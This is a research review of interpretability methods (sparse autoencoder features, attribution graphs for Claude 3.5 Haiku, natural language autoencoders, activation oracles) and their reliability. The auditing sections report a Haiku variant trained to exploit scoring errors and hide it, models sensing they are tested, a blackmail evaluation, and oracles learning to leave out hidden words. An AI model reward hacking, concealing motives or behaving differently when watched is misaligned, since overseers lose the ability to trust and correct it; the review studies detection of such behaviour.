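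They also offer a mathematical reason to expect cue words. In the simplest case, an autoencoder's penalty on using many features lowers every activation by a fixed amount and sets small ones to zero. Suppose a cue word contributes an activation of 1 in a single direction, while the reasoning contributes 0.1 in each of 100 directions. The two parts are equally large overall, since √(100 × 0.1²) = 1. If the penalty subtracts 0.2, the cue keeps an activation of 0.8 and the reasoning disappears. Real autoencoders learn their directions during training, so this only illustrates why sparsity could favour simple cues.

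Ma and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with an autoencoder from Galichin and colleagues. On mathematics problems, 77 of the 100 features they ranked highest responded to inserted words. Because they used their own ranking, this doesn't directly test the features that Galichin and colleagues had named. The earlier method looked for features that respond to particular words, so we would expect a response to those words. Whether the features also respond to the same reasoning in other words remains an open question.

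In a small steering experiment, Ma and colleagues amplified three features in Gemma 3 12B, one at a time. Accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. They describe the changes as minimal or harmful, but the first two drops are large, so those two features clearly affect the output. However, strong steering could damage a model's answers whether or not a feature is related to reasoning.

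### "Deception" features

Templeton and colleagues associated some of the millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet with lying, deception and the pursuit of power. They found that amplifying or suppressing such features changes the model's output. These features attract attention because, if the labels are right, developers might be able to notice when a model is lying, or prevent it.

A feature labeled "deception" might respond to stories about liars, to false statements by anyone, or to the model's own intention to mislead the user. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. A model trained on many novels must represent lies in some way, so finding a feature for them is unsurprising and provides little evidence about the model's honesty.

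Their tests of another feature show how to narrow down such a label. The feature was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, so it might have detected errors in code, errors in Python or spelling mistakes in general. It also activated on similar errors in two other programming languages and on a division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence, which supports the label "code error". Steering the feature in both directions also supported this label. Amplifying it made the model report an error in correct code, and suppressing it made the model predict the output of faulty code as if the fault were not there.

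A comparable test for deception would need texts about lying in which the model has no reason to lie, false answers caused by ignorance, and false answers to questions that the model can otherwise answer correctly. The last group is the hardest to collect, because researchers have to show that the model could have answered correctly. Without these comparisons, they can't rule out that a feature active on a dishonest answer is responding to the topic of the conversation.

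As with refusal, steering can't settle the matter alone. A feature for stories about liars could make a model write more dishonest text when amplified, just as the Golden Gate Bridge feature made Claude describe itself as the bridge. Some experiments also change more than the feature. If researchers replace the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, they discard whatever it failed to capture. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the change:

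new activations = old activations + D × (new feature values − old feature values)

where D holds the feature directions. As with ablation, the new activations may still be unlike any that occur naturally.

A feature could be useful for detecting deception without being useful for preventing it. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) found a similar gap in GPT-2 small when the model had to choose between "John" and "Mary". Some autoencoder features were much more active when a particular name was the right answer. Ablating one lowered that name's advantage by about 0.7 logits, but the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly with fifteen of them ablated at once. The most selective features also tended to have weaker effects, although a comparison of fifteen features is weak evidence for a general rule. When Munigety changed the wording of the prompts, the features often activated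 as before but influenced the answer much less.

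## Attribution graphs and the stories told about Claude 3.5 Haiku

An accurate label for a feature doesn't explain how a model gets from a prompt to an answer. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for building attribution graphs, which join features into a diagram of how a model produces a single answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses it to explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, does a range of tasks.

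### How researchers build a graph

An attribution graph describes a stand-in for Haiku in which features replace the neurons. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Instead of rebuilding a list of activations, a transcoder takes what goes into a layer of neurons and predicts what comes out. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the neuron output of that layer and all later ones:

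feature activations at layer m = threshold(encoder weights × residual stream at layer m)
predicted neuron output at layer n = sum over layers m up to n of (decoder weights from m to n × feature activations at layer m)

The threshold function sets small values to zero, and training penalises active features, as it does in a sparse autoencoder. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Human judgement also affects this number, because the researchers aimed for a level of sparsity that had given them interpretable graphs in early trials.

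Substituting these predictions for the neuron layers produces a replacement model, a rough copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested how closely such copies matched an 18-layer research model, using words that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Their best replacement model chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time. This figure doesn't apply to Haiku, whose transcoder had a larger reconstruction error (21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model).

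To study a particular prompt, the researchers build a *local* replacement model. They add error terms that correct the transcoder's errors on that prompt, and they freeze the attention patterns at their values in Haiku. The error terms guarantee that the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as Haiku, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

Freezing attention, along with a rescaling step called normalisation, makes the effect of one feature on another a simple multiplication:

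edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t
total input to t = sum of all edges into t

The weight combines every route from s to t that doesn't pass through another feature. The nodes of the graph are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the likely outputs. Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so a program prunes the graph. It takes the absolute values of the edges, scales those into each node so that they add up to 1, stores them in a matrix A and calculates

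influence = A + A² + A³ + ...

where A covers direct connections, A² covers paths of two steps, and so on. By default, the program keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, which removes about nine nodes in ten. Ameisen and colleagues describe their thresholds as arbitrary. In one example, raising this one from 80% to 95% increased the number of nodes from 55 to 236.

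People do most of the remaining work. They label the features by examining the texts that activate them and the words the features promote, sometimes starting from a machine-written label. They then merge features into groups called supernodes. For example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but the researchers treated them as one because the prompt asks for an acronym and only the initial D matters.

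Grouping features by what matters for one prompt is reasonable, but it leaves researchers a lot of freedom. In a graph about the basketball player Michael Jordan, one supernode includes a feature that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to his name. The researchers tried automatic clustering but found no method that could produce all the groups they needed. They also chose which supernodes to include in the final diagram. They deliberately did not measure how much of the output that diagram explains, because the diagrams omit necessary but obvious parts, such as features that mark a prompt as being about mathematics.

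### What an intervention can test

A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers alter a supernode's features in Haiku itself and see what changes. They usually set the features to a negative multiple of their normal activation, because setting them to zero often has too little effect. Each feature writes to several layers, so they apply the change over a range of layers. They hold the neuron outputs in that range fixed and let the later layers recompute.

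Part of this test is almost certain to succeed. Suppose the graph shows that feature A activates feature B, B activates C, and C raises the logit of some word. If B lies within the altered range, inhibiting A lowers B almost by definition, because the same calculation produced the edge between them. The effects on C and on the word are the informative results. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to the effect on Haiku's actual output.

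The researchers fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they couldn't regroup features to fit the results. But they chose the strength of each intervention, and Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several layer ranges and used the one with the largest effect. The interventions can therefore show that an effect exists and its direction, but they are much weaker evidence of its normal size.

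### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it could have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. Together, these activate features that promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues inferred that Haiku really takes both steps. They also found direct edges from Dallas to Austin and concluded that a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route.

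Inhibiting the Dallas features made the Texas features less active, hardly changed the "say a capital" features, and led Haiku to name the capital of a different state. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features and left the Texas features mostly unchanged. These results support the claim of two separate branches, but they are weak evidence for the Texas step, because inhibiting the Dallas features would also break a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

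Replacing the middle step is a better test. The researchers inhibited the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated California features, taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, in their place. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". It should still have answered "Austin" if no later part of the model used the Texas features, and damage to the model alone wouldn't explain why the answer was the capital of the inserted state. Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, although these needed stronger activations.

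The swap is good evidence that Haiku can use a representation of the state to find the capital. It doesn't show how much this route contributes to the usual answer compared with the shortcut, partly because the researchers had to set feature activations well outside their normal range.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues expected to find that the model improvised, writing most of the line and choosing a rhyming word only at the end.

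The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line. There, before Haiku had written any of the line, features for the rhyming sound activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit", which then influenced the choice of the last word. The researchers inferred that Haiku chooses a target word in advance and writes towards it.

Suppressing the features for the candidate words at the line break, or inserting others, strongly affected the last word of the second line. If Haiku were improvising, these changes should have made little difference, since the first line was still there to rhyme with. The researchers also tried suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" while adding a feature for "green" at each position in turn. This worked only at the line break, whereas a feature that simply promotes the word "green" should have worked best just before the end of the line.

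The target also affected words in the middle of the line. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features activate features that are active before comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku produced a transition that suited "habit" instead. If the early features had mattered only for the last word, "like" should have stayed. When Haiku rewrote the whole line after such a change, the sentence structure changed too.

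The researchers then inserted features for "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. Haiku ended the line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases, sometimes without rhyming. After a line ending in "Claude", for example, it ended the next one with "green". One of their examples for "rabbit" ends with "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

These experiments are strong evidence that an early representation of the last word can shape the whole line, but weaker evidence of how often this happens. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they couldn't tell whether the transcoder had missed the features in the other half or Haiku hadn't planned. They also make the stronger claim that Haiku considers several alternatives. The "rabbit" and "habit" features are active at the same time, which shows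 that Haiku represents both words, but not that it compares them.

### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and they call those examples a biased sample. They add that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

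The largest gap is attention. Because the method freezes attention patterns, a graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but it doesn't show how the induction head found the earlier "Sally". On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active on text following "(B)", but didn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as correct. Later tools are meant to fill this gap, including one from OpenMOSS, listed by Neuronpedia (2026), that also traces attention.

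Sometimes error terms hide the cause of a behavior. When Haiku refused a scrambled-spelling request for malicious software, the researchers couldn't trace what had led it to refuse because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms.

The features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Larger transcoders had even narrower features. So when people group features into a supernode such as "say Austin", they are partly putting back together a concept that the transcoder had split.

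An attribution graph can be simpler than the model it describes. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, transcoders trained separately on each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer. The resulting graph is much easier to read, but if the original model builds up its answer over several layers, the graph doesn't show this.

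To check the graphs more generally, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They also made the same changes in the research model and its local replacement. One layer later, activations had changed in similar directions in both models (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the two diverged considerably over further layers. Stories with many steps therefore need more direct tests than stories with one or two.

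### Three accounts of addition

Arithmetic allows a more complete check on the labels. The researchers ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to see exactly which sums activated each feature. The check corrected a label they had based on examples of ordinary text. They had thought the feature detected any sum ending in 5, but it was for adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9.

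For 36 + 59, the graph has parallel paths. One combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a sum ending in 5. Together they select 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had found the answer, its reply described the school method of carrying a one, which isn't what they found in the graph.

Inhibiting the feature for a last digit of 6 suppressed the rest of the last-digit path and left the approximate path mostly intact. If Haiku had used a single procedure, the inhibition should have disrupted both paths. Haiku's answer changed to 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9, but inhibiting the 9 feature gave 91, where the same reasoning predicts 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers.

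The label "6 + 9" also fit the feature's behavior outside arithmetic problems. The feature was active when Haiku had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected if the label is correct.

Other researchers have described addition in language models differently. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues proposed a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a pattern in the numbers and promote the answers that fit it. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark proposed that models add using trigonometry, with a version of the Clock algorithm found in small networks. In their account, a model represents a number by its size and by its position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

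| Account | Unit of explanation | How a model adds 36 and 59 |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Neurons | Many partial rules each promote a set of answers, and 95 gets the most support |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Directions for size and for positions on circles | The model adds angles on each circle, and the results agree on 95 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Transcoder features | Separate paths find the rough size and the last digit, then combine |

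These accounts differ largely in their level of description. On a circle that repeats every 10 numbers, each step is 36°, so 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, which is the same as 180°, the position of 5. A table in which 6 and 9 give 5 describes the same result. Ameisen and colleagues treat their paths as high- and low-precision versions of the trigonometric method. They also found close counterparts to Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics and added the connections between them, so they call their account a "graph of heuristics".

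The method accounts for some of the rest. The graphs contain "lookup table" features, such as the one for 6 + 9, between the features for the inputs and those for the sum. Ameisen and colleagues explain why something has to come between them. Before the threshold, a feature's total is a contribution from one number plus a contribution from the other, so

total(1, 4) + total(2, 3) = total(1, 3) + total(2, 4)

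A feature for sums of 5 should be active on both pairs on the left and inactive on both pairs on the right. This is impossible, because if both totals on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too. The researchers attribute the extra step to the architecture of the model and the transcoder. But a transcoder trained to keep few features active may produce a table of separate digit pairs where another method would describe a smooth wave.

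Some of the differences go beyond description. Some important features in Haiku respond to sums that begin with particular digits, such as 95, and waves can't describe these well. Kantamneni and Tegmark's directions preserved much, but not all, of their models' performance, which is consistent with the trigonometric account leaving something out.

There is less evidence that the models themselves differ. The 18-layer research model had the same families of features as Haiku, but they were less precise, and it answered 98.6% of the sums correctly compared with Haiku's 100%. This suggests that a better model may use a more precise version of the same approach. However, neither of the other two groups studied Haiku, so we can't fully separate the effect of the model from that of the method.

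### Repeating the work on open models

Outside researchers can't run these experiments on Haiku because its weights aren't public. Anthropic therefore released software for making attribution graphs of open models, with an interface on Neuronpedia. In August 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced joint replications and extensions by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire AI, EleutherAI and Decode.

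The Dallas story has held up well in Google's Gemma 2 2B, a much-studied open model. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tested 100 similar prompts, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. Their automatic method found a group of features for the right state or country in 97 of the prompts. Removing the group's contribution made the correct answer less likely, and doubling it made the answer more likely, even on prompts that Gemma had got wrong.

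The evidence for planning in Gemma is much weaker. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had a language model pick ten that looked interesting, and selected two of these by hand. One was an unfinished sentence about a highway that begins to follow "the North". Gemma predicted "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water. Gemma's full continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River".

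Patel and colleagues suggest that the river features reflect planning. But the features might only help Gemma choose "Fork", a common part of river names, and have no effect on the later word "River". *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) explains a stricter standard for planning, which Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen set in a 2026 study of rhymes. The model must represent the planned word before writing it, and that representation must affect what it writes. The river example meets at most the first condition. Researchers could test the second by intervening on the river features and checking whether the rest of the phrase changes.

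### Automating the supernodes

Annotating one graph by hand can take one to two hours, so both of these 2026 papers tried to automate the grouping. Birardi and Paulo have a language model write four or five short prompts about the concepts in the original prompt. They then record where each feature is most active. In the Dallas prompt, one feature peaked on "is", which could mean that it detects "is". On the other prompts it peaked on "is", "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so they labelled it "say capital".

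Fixed rules sort the features into detectors for a single word, detectors for a broader concept, features for a relationship, and features that promote a word. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Anyone can check why a feature ended up in its group, but the grouping still involves human judgement because the researchers tuned the rules' thresholds on a few pilot graphs. They did not measure how much the groups depend on these thresholds.

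To test the groups, they tried to change Gemma's answer, such as from Indianapolis to Saint Paul, by suppressing the features for the original answer and amplifying those for the target. As controls, they repeated this with the same number of random features from the same layers and, separately, with the features that had the most influence in the graph, regardless of their labels. The table gives the share of swaps that produced the target answer.

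| Task | Swaps tried | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labels contain information that influence alone doesn't provide. Unlike Ameisen and colleagues, Birardi and Paulo left attention free to respond, which makes a successful swap harder to dismiss as an artefact. However, they tried several combinations of features at several strengths and counted the best result. Some combinations changed only the features for the answer, and success with those doesn't show that Gemma passes through the middle step.

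In three of the four tasks, the random control features weakened the original answer more than the labelled ones did, although they hardly ever produced the target. If an experiment only suppresses features, a weaker original answer is therefore poor evidence that a supernode has the right label. The Haiku experiments that replaced Texas with California, or "rabbit" with "green", are more convincing for this reason.

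For the Dallas prompt, Birardi and Paulo compared their groups with a human annotation. Their method sorted 458 features into eight supernodes, while the human version had 21 features in five. With Austin as the target and each of the other 49 states as the starting point, the automatic groups succeeded 40 times and the human ones 38 times. Nobody had annotated the graphs for the other states by hand, so the human result was only partly based on human annotation.

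Patel and colleagues used a simpler method. GPT-5 mini described each feature and then sorted the descriptions into supernodes, for about 5 to 60 cents per graph. They compared the results with groups made by people on 15 graphs by asking a language model to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to a given supernode, and the five texts out of ten that activated its features.

| Groups | Finding the feature | Finding the texts |
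|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

GPT-5 mini's groups scored higher than the human groups in the first column partly because it formed them from written descriptions, and this test consists of matching written descriptions. When the test used the texts themselves, the human and automatic groups did about equally well. GPT-5 mini was also given the prompt and Gemma's most likely answers while grouping the features. It can surely identify Dallas as a city in Texas, so this information gave it good clues about which features to look for in the 100 prompts about capitals.

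Arithmetic was a harder test, because the right groups aren't obvious from the prompt. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for about 200 addition problems and had a language model sort the 1,885 supernode names. Of these, 1,228 referred to surface details, such as a particular digit or the plus sign, and 542 referred to producing a number. Only 12 named any arithmetic mechanism. Yet on a sample of 20 of these graphs, the supernodes scored 87% for finding the feature and 70% for finding the texts. The scores measure whether the members of a group belong together, so a group for "plus sign" can score well without explaining how Gemma adds.

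## Explanations that a trained model writes from activations

Attribution graphs need a person or a language model to name and group the features. Two newer tools don't use features. In a natural language autoencoder, a trained model receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. An activation oracle answers a question about the activation, such as which language the input text is in. Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders in its safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, so it matters whether their descriptions are true.

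### How a natural language autoencoder works

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method with two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation, where a word's embedding would normally go, and writes an explanation of it. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and tries to reproduce the activation. The design resembles a sparse autoencoder with English text in place of the dictionary.

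Training minimises

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is an activation scaled to length 1, z is the verbaliser's explanation of it, R(z) is the reconstructor's output, and ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between the two. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error. Researchers report the result as

variance explained = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − average activation‖²

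which is 0 for a system that always guesses the average activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction.

The loss measures how close the reconstructor's output is to the activation h, and the explanation affects the loss only through that output. The loss therefore doesn't penalize a false statement if the reconstruction is still close to h, or reward a true statement that doesn't improve the reconstruction. It also doesn't require the explanation to be in English, and in some early runs the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstruction improved.

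To prevent this, the researchers first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They gave Claude passages of text and asked it to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to the style of these summaries. The explanations therefore get their readable English, and presumably some of their content, from one model's guesses about another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces unknown biases.

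The summaries alone gave a variance explained of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The explanations also became more informative, though sometimes only slightly. On one set of classification questions, the accuracy of answers based on the explanations for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. To check whether the explanations contained a private code between the two parts, the researchers reworded them, reordered their points or translated them into French. The reconstructions got only a little worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

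An explanation can still be false when its words have their ordinary meaning. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes an experiment in which Michael Zhang and Alex Turner started one autoencoder from deliberately implausible summaries. It reconstructed activations about as well as a normal autoencoder, with a variance explained of 0.68 against 0.70, but a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one.

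### Auditing Claude

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the prompt mentioned vodka and the reply was in Russian, but the explanations referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared. Opus still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. This is the most convincing of their cases, because the explanations led them to training examples that can be checked without relying on the explanations.

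In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a calculation whose answer is 491. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were active on the original question and outweighed the tool's result. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer, so the researchers didn't conclude that it had planned to deceive.

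The reconstructor also makes it possible to test an explanation by editing it:

steering direction = R(edited explanation) − R(original explanation)

In the explanation for the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited the rest to match. Adding the resulting direction at the line break changed the rhyme about half the time. That could happen just because the direction promotes the word "mouse".

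A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus almost always gave an even number. They edited the explanation of a single token, changing it from rewarding even numbers to penalising them. Steering with this edit produced more odd answers than steering with a random direction. But the behaviour itself was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

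Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captures what Opus believes about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, offer a weaker reading: the direction carries the content of the edit, so Opus may respond to it much as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. The original state affects the choice, but it could be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, rather than a belief about the reward.

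Anthropic also tested the method on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. An automated auditor had to find the motive behind the model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. According to Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% with other tools. The autoencoder started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so its weights already contained the relevant knowledge. When autoencoders were trained on a later layer, their explanations mentioned particular habits but not the motive that connected them.

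The hardest claim to check is that Claude sometimes suspects it is being tested without saying so. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if the explanation for any of them referred to an evaluation. By this measure, Opus showed awareness in 16% of responses on a test of destructive actions in coding, 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, and under 1% in ordinary conversations. More realistic prompts lowered the rate or left it unchanged, and steering with a direction for evaluation awareness raised or lowered it as expected.

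Šekrst and Geld accept that some state distinguishes tests from normal use. But a state that tracked artificial prompts or benchmark formats would pass the same checks, so the checks don't establish that the model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend the measure only for comparisons. In a test of whether Opus would blackmail an engineer, the measure found less awareness than Opus had openly expressed. The randomly chosen tokens often missed the relevant passage, and even tokens right beside it had explanations with no sign of awareness.

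### Invented details

Readers can check an explanation's claims about the input against the text, and many of the details are wrong. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations made false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training.

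Claims about the theme of a text were true more often than names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether any single claim was true. The researchers therefore read explanations for their themes, give more weight to repeated claims, and look for independent evidence before relying on either.

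This advice is sensible, but it is based on claims about the input. Nobody has shown that it works equally well for claims about what the model intends or believes. Repetition is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, because one verbaliser writes all the explanations and may make the same mistake on similar activations.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in open models. A language model split each explanation into separate claims and compared them with the source text. For four autoencoders released by Anthropic, the source text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the claims. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three models, this share rose as the reconstruction improved.

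One source text gives the real name of a man called Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gave "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The topic and some of the letters were right, but every name was wrong. Such explanations still carry a lot of information. A language model given only the explanations from the released autoencoders picked a text's true continuation from ten candidates 97–99% of the time. The rate of unsupported claims may also overstate the number of false ones, since an explanation can describe what the model predicts will come next, which the earlier text needn't support.

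### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld explain how a false account can reconstruct well. An explanation might describe a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first half may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation. If the second half instead claimed that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the loss would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction. By contrast, when researchers replaced Texas with California in Haiku's activations, a wrong account of the activations' role would have led to a wrong prediction of the model's answer.

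Denamganaï tested a version of this argument on a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, using the reconstructor in place of a human reader. The reconstructor turned each candidate explanation into an activation, and the test selected the candidate whose activation was closest to the real one. It selected the correct explanation over explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. In a separate test, matching each explanation to one of 40 activations gave the correct activation in 95.0% of cases, compared with 2.5% expected from guessing.

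Another language model then falsified claims in the explanations while keeping nearly all the wording, in one case changing "trademark" to "copyright". The falsified versions still picked out the right activation in 94.9% of cases. In direct comparisons with versions that had one false claim, the originals won only 60.2% of the time. With 35 conversations and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, this is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

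The angles between activations show why. The reconstruction of an unaltered explanation is already about 22 degrees away from the true activation. Changing one word moves it by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error, so

new error ≈ √(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

Consistent with this, a falsehood raised the error by 0.06 degrees on average, while substituting the explanation of a different activation raised it by 23.86 degrees. A light rewording that kept every claim true raised it by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much as the falsehood. The loss can therefore penalise a change of wording far more than a false claim.

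The 60.2% figure needs more caution than the angles. Denamganaï considers the reconstructor a generous substitute for a person, because it trained alongside the verbaliser and has the real activation. But a person reads words instead of comparing angles, and can consult the conversation or the explanations of neighbouring tokens. The experiment also assumes that the original explanations were true. Lek and colleagues found that the source text supported only about 7% of the claims from a released autoencoder for the same Qwen model. Some comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, which would push the result towards 50% even if the reconstructor could distinguish true claims from false ones.

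The test covered one small model, one position in each conversation, and only claims about the input. Its percentages can't be applied to the much larger autoencoders for Claude, where deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones. But the reason for those percentages also applies to the larger autoencoders, because they too were trained with a loss that doesn't compare a true account of an activation with a false one.

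### Activation oracles

An activation oracle lets researchers ask about a topic instead of waiting for it to come up in an autoencoder's explanation. Adam Karvonen and colleagues introduced the name in 2025 for language models trained on activations paired with questions and known answers. But a question also suggests a plausible answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some of their verbalisers further as oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by 10%. One oracle, asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about a memorable brand name.

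*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists three problems with activation oracles. They hallucinate, and their answers are often too vague for any evidence to prove wrong. They can also succeed by text inversion, which means working out the surrounding text from the activation and answering from that. A model that had only read the text could do as well, so a correct answer gives no information about the examined model's internal state beyond what it had read. Denamganaï cites research by Millicent Li and colleagues in which the text alone was enough to solve existing benchmarks for such tools.

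One task that avoids text inversion asks the oracle to find a secret word from the activations of a model trained to hint at the word without ever writing it. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tried this with four oracles and 20 secret words, asking each oracle 6,000 questions. When the oracles could answer freely, their most likely answer named the right word in 22–43% of cases. When the researchers compared the probabilities each oracle gave to the 20 words, the right one ranked first in 53–65% of cases. The oracles thus had information that they often failed to write down, producing words such as "secret" or "password" instead.

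Torrielli and colleagues also tested whether an oracle's confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The oracles' stated confidence was useless. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another stated higher confidence, on average, when it was wrong. Sampling twenty answers and using the share that agreed as the confidence worked better. A correct answer then received higher confidence than an incorrect one in 72–89% of comparisons, compared with 40–53% for stated confidence. Scoring a list of candidate answers worked better still, but an auditor looking for an unknown motive has no such list.

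Researchers can also filter answers by whether repeated samples agree. On a secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues kept an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the questions still had an answer.

Filtering doesn't help if an oracle has learned to leave something out. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on activations from models that were hiding a particular word. In the clearest comparison, oracles trained on a model with the same secret recovered the hidden word 35% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with other secrets and 94% for an ordinary oracle.

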